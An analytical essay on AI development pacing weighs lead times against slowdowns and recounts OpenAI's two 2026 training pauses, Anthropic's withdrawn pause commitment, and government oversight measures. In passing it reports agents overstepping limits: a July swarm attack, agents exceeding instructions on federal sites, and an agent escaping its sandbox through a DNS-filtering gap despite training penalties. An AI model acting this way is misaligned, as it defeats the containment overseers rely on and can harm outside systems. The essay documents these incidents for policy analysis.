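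The next table compares several slowdowns with leads of three and six months, on the assumption that each day of waiting shortens the lead by a full day. This is close to Lifland's estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

| Slowdown | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | 15% | 8% |
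| Anthropic's postponement of pretraining | about 6 weeks | just under half | just under a quarter |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days | two thirds to all of it | a third to a half |
| The extra time Amodei wants for alignment | 1 to 2 years | 4 to 8 times the lead | 2 to 4 times the lead |

Judging by Lifland's estimate, postponing pretraining probably sets a developer back far less than the table suggests. Repeated waits could set it back much more. If a company developed two significantly better models a year and waited 60 to 90 days each time, it would lose four to six months of progress annually. A rival that started six months behind and never waited would catch up in 12 to 18 months.

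If an American law required every American company to wait, none would fall behind another, and only the lead over China would matter. Amodei's plan depends on that lead being long enough for a few waiting periods. But both leads in the table are far shorter than the year or two he thinks alignment needs, so a waiting period could allow time for particular fixes and for negotiations, but little else.

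How long such fixes take is easier to judge now, because OpenAI has slowed down twice without waiting for its rivals.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, but it had already taken place by then. The company describes it as two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and dates it to the period after the Hugging Face attack. Other restrictions lasted longer:

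| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shuts down the service that runs its training sandboxes, then restores it with more restrictions |
| Weeks after 20 July | Pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Pauses work on its next model, Astra, that doesn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Says its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
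| 28 August | Restarts that run |
| 3 September | Begins releasing Astra |
| 25 September | Announces a second pause in frontier training |
| 1 October | Resumes training without internet access |

The restrictions of 7 August had a different cause from the earlier ones. Astra hadn't taken part in the July attack, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

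On 18 August, OpenAI's Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment, said the company was still far from back to normal. Ten days later, it restarted its largest run. The model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem also began training that day, possibly in the same run. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The delay gave the company time to test and strengthen these protections, but not all of the improvement came from slowing down, because some of the alignment work had started much earlier.

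The release began two days later (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*) and reached more paying customers the next day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Less than four weeks had passed since the restrictions on Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have released the model without them, and its leaders had declined to estimate the delay.

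The delay doesn't seem to have put OpenAI behind its rivals. At launch, the company said Astra was better than Anthropic's most advanced models. In the payoff table, a company that slowed alone got nothing, which is too pessimistic for a delay of a few weeks. But this is a single case, and OpenAI had another way to limit its losses.

### Where the computing power went

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the restrictions reduced the computing power assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that other models had been using almost three times as much as Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

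OpenAI concludes that companies will naturally move restricted computing power to other research. This can still make people safer, since the other models were presumably less capable hackers than Astra. But in terms of the game, a company could publicly keep a promise to slow one model while using nearly all the same chips to catch up in other ways. A rival would need to see how the company was using all its chips to know how much it had really slowed.

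The earlier restrictions had a larger effect. When OpenAI shut down its sandbox service on 20 July, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted. Until 6 August, more than half of the computing power still used for Astra-class training went to runs meant mainly to test safety and security improvements. A restriction on shared infrastructure is therefore harder to get around than one on a particular model. It also addresses the July attack more directly, because the agents used that infrastructure to find one another.

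The same document also helps explain why Amodei's waiting period would slow a company's research. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent labour for every working day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices. A company that couldn't use its newest model for research would lose some of that help, though its older models could still do much of the work. OpenAI admits in the document that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully builds its own successors, a passage that Fortune (2026) also highlighted.

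### The second pause

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, after disclosing that day that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

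The more direct cause was another escape from a sandbox. An agent assigned to find information failed to reach a search engine. It then used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three minutes. A Chinese report gives the date as 20 September, while Reuters gives it as 2 September.

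This was much better than OpenAI's response in July. OpenAI said it would abandon the training run in which the escape happened and start a new one with more work on alignment. The agent had tried to escape even though its training already penalised this. The pause covered training, testing and any internal use of the latest models with tools, but not ChatGPT or the company's paid services.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause, and barred its frontier models from the internet during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, published three weeks later. The day before that report, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The pause had ended before these outside investigators made the weaknesses public, and perhaps before anyone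 had found them.

Both pauses show that a company can stop dangerous work quickly and repair a known fault within weeks, even while its competitors continue. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year to solve a problem with no known solution. Helen Toner, formerly on OpenAI's board, sees the first pause as a possible guide for other companies. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. This definition is sensible, but OpenAI chose the standards and decided when it had met them.

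### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic once made a stronger commitment than any of this, promising to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the policy's reason, which is that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". Less careful developers would take the lead, and the developer that paused would have less influence on how others build the most capable models.

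The argument against one company pausing alone is reasonable if the other developers are less careful and the pause is long enough for the company to lose its lead. It is weak for a two-week pause. It also does not cover the case in which the pausing company has the most dangerous model, because stopping that model could make the world safer even if a competitor eventually builds something similar.

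This objection also applies only to pausing alone, which in the payoff table means slowing down while the other company races. It gives no reason to avoid promising to slow down if the other company does too. Amodei's later proposals for common rules are consistent with the objection.

On 14 August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause, reversing the two companies' usual roles. The different decisions could reflect different safeguards, but outsiders couldn't easily check either company's judgement. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests.

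Anthropic did slow some work afterwards. According to a Chinese newspaper's account of OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the set-up of some of its reinforcement learning environments, and paused non-essential training. None of these steps replaced the withdrawn promise, because Anthropic decided on each one at the time rather than committing to it in advance.

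A company's employees may push it to slow down even when its competitors don't. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. A company gains less from racing if enough valuable researchers would leave because of it. But Freedman expects market pressure to affect how long such efforts last, and both companies were preparing to go public.

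### What governments have required

A government can punish companies that race or force them all to slow down together. The US government has already shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model very quickly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

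The order was binding, unlike the companies' promises, but withdrawing a model only takes it away from customers, and IM1 had none. The government had also set up a voluntary framework that June, under which it could see top models up to 30 days before their release, but this would not have covered IM1 either. A company could respond to such checks by keeping its models internal for longer, and they might be working on their successors during that time.

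The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, covers oversight within the companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

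The auditors could make breaches easier to notice, which is one of the two conditions for a stable agreement. But the accord is voluntary, so it does little to reduce the gain from cheating, and it doesn't set a pace for the auditors to check. Its value for swarms will depend on whether the January standards require a company to record which agents can reach one another and to monitor internal tests. Auditors could then catch a situation like the one in July, which they would probably miss if the standards covered only the release of finished models.

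The United States has so far agreed to talk with China. Condon reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Amodei welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

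A hotline would be useful if a swarm spread from one country's computers to the other's, because whoever noticed first could warn the owner. But it wouldn't show either side whether the other was training a more capable model. The countries also haven't set any limit on training yet.

After the September meeting, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. But a longer lead lets a country slow down with less risk of being overtaken, as the comparison of lead times shows, so being ahead could also be a reason to slow down. Trump's conclusion follows only if the country needs to protect the lead itself, or if a slowdown would last long enough to use it up.

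Press and legal accounts of these measures mention no rule on how many agents a company may run together or how those agents may communicate. The measures would apply to swarms only indirectly, through checks on a model or on a company's controls.

### What delay costs

OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to hacking and long-running agent tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

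Amodei emphasises the largest possible harm from waiting, which is that people will die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Suppose AI would eventually produce a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year. If a 90-day wait delayed the cure by 90 days, about 250,000 more people would die of the disease. The same wait would save as many lives on average if it cut a quarter of a percentage point from the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people.

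Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. A new drug has to go through trials whatever the pace of AI, so a 90-day wait for a model might delay a cure by much less. But repeated waits would add up, and AI might help with many diseases at once. Nobody has measured how much a wait reduces the risk of catastrophe, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about it, so people who agree about the value of new medicines can still disagree about whether to wait.

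A company loses less from a delay if it uses the time well. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, so that this work could resume while other research waited. Amodei's waiting period could make a similar exception for safety work. Otherwise, a rule that stopped a company from using its best model to improve future models might also stop it from using that model to make them safer.

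### Calling for pacing while racing

The companies asking for slower AI development are also the ones competing to develop it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI promised to take the time that safety required. Two days later it released the model and said it was better than its main competitor's. Anthropic published a blog post in June that, according to Axios, called for a global pause. In August it saw no need to pause its own models, and by November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible. A company can consistently want everyone to pause while refusing to pause alone, but it is harder to reconcile the June call for a pause with Amodei's November essay calling one infeasible.

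On 18 November, critics made this complaint about Anthropic in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise that Anthropic had withdrawn in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

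Some signatories want faster development, so they presumably signed for reasons other than wanting Anthropic to slow down. The number of signatures is therefore a better measure of distrust in the company than of support for a pause.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei responds to the charge of racing by saying that his "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that the "race to the top" strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

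That last point weakens one reason for staying in the lead. If Anthropic could influence its competitors from second place, it could wait longer than 14 days without losing that influence. Amodei can reply that its influence would be smaller, but he doesn't show that the difference justifies how much a leader speeds up the whole field.

The July attack suggests that if only Anthropic stopped, other companies would still have agents capable of serious harm. The critics' statement about one company doesn't explain how to stop the rest. But it does show that, in the game, a company that says it would slow down if others did must give them some way to know it means it.

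Anthropic could publish the terms on which it would pause, including which competitors would have to join, how each would prove that it had slowed its internal work, and how long the pause would last. It could do this without bringing back its old promise, and the reason it gave in February for refusing to pause alone would not prevent it.
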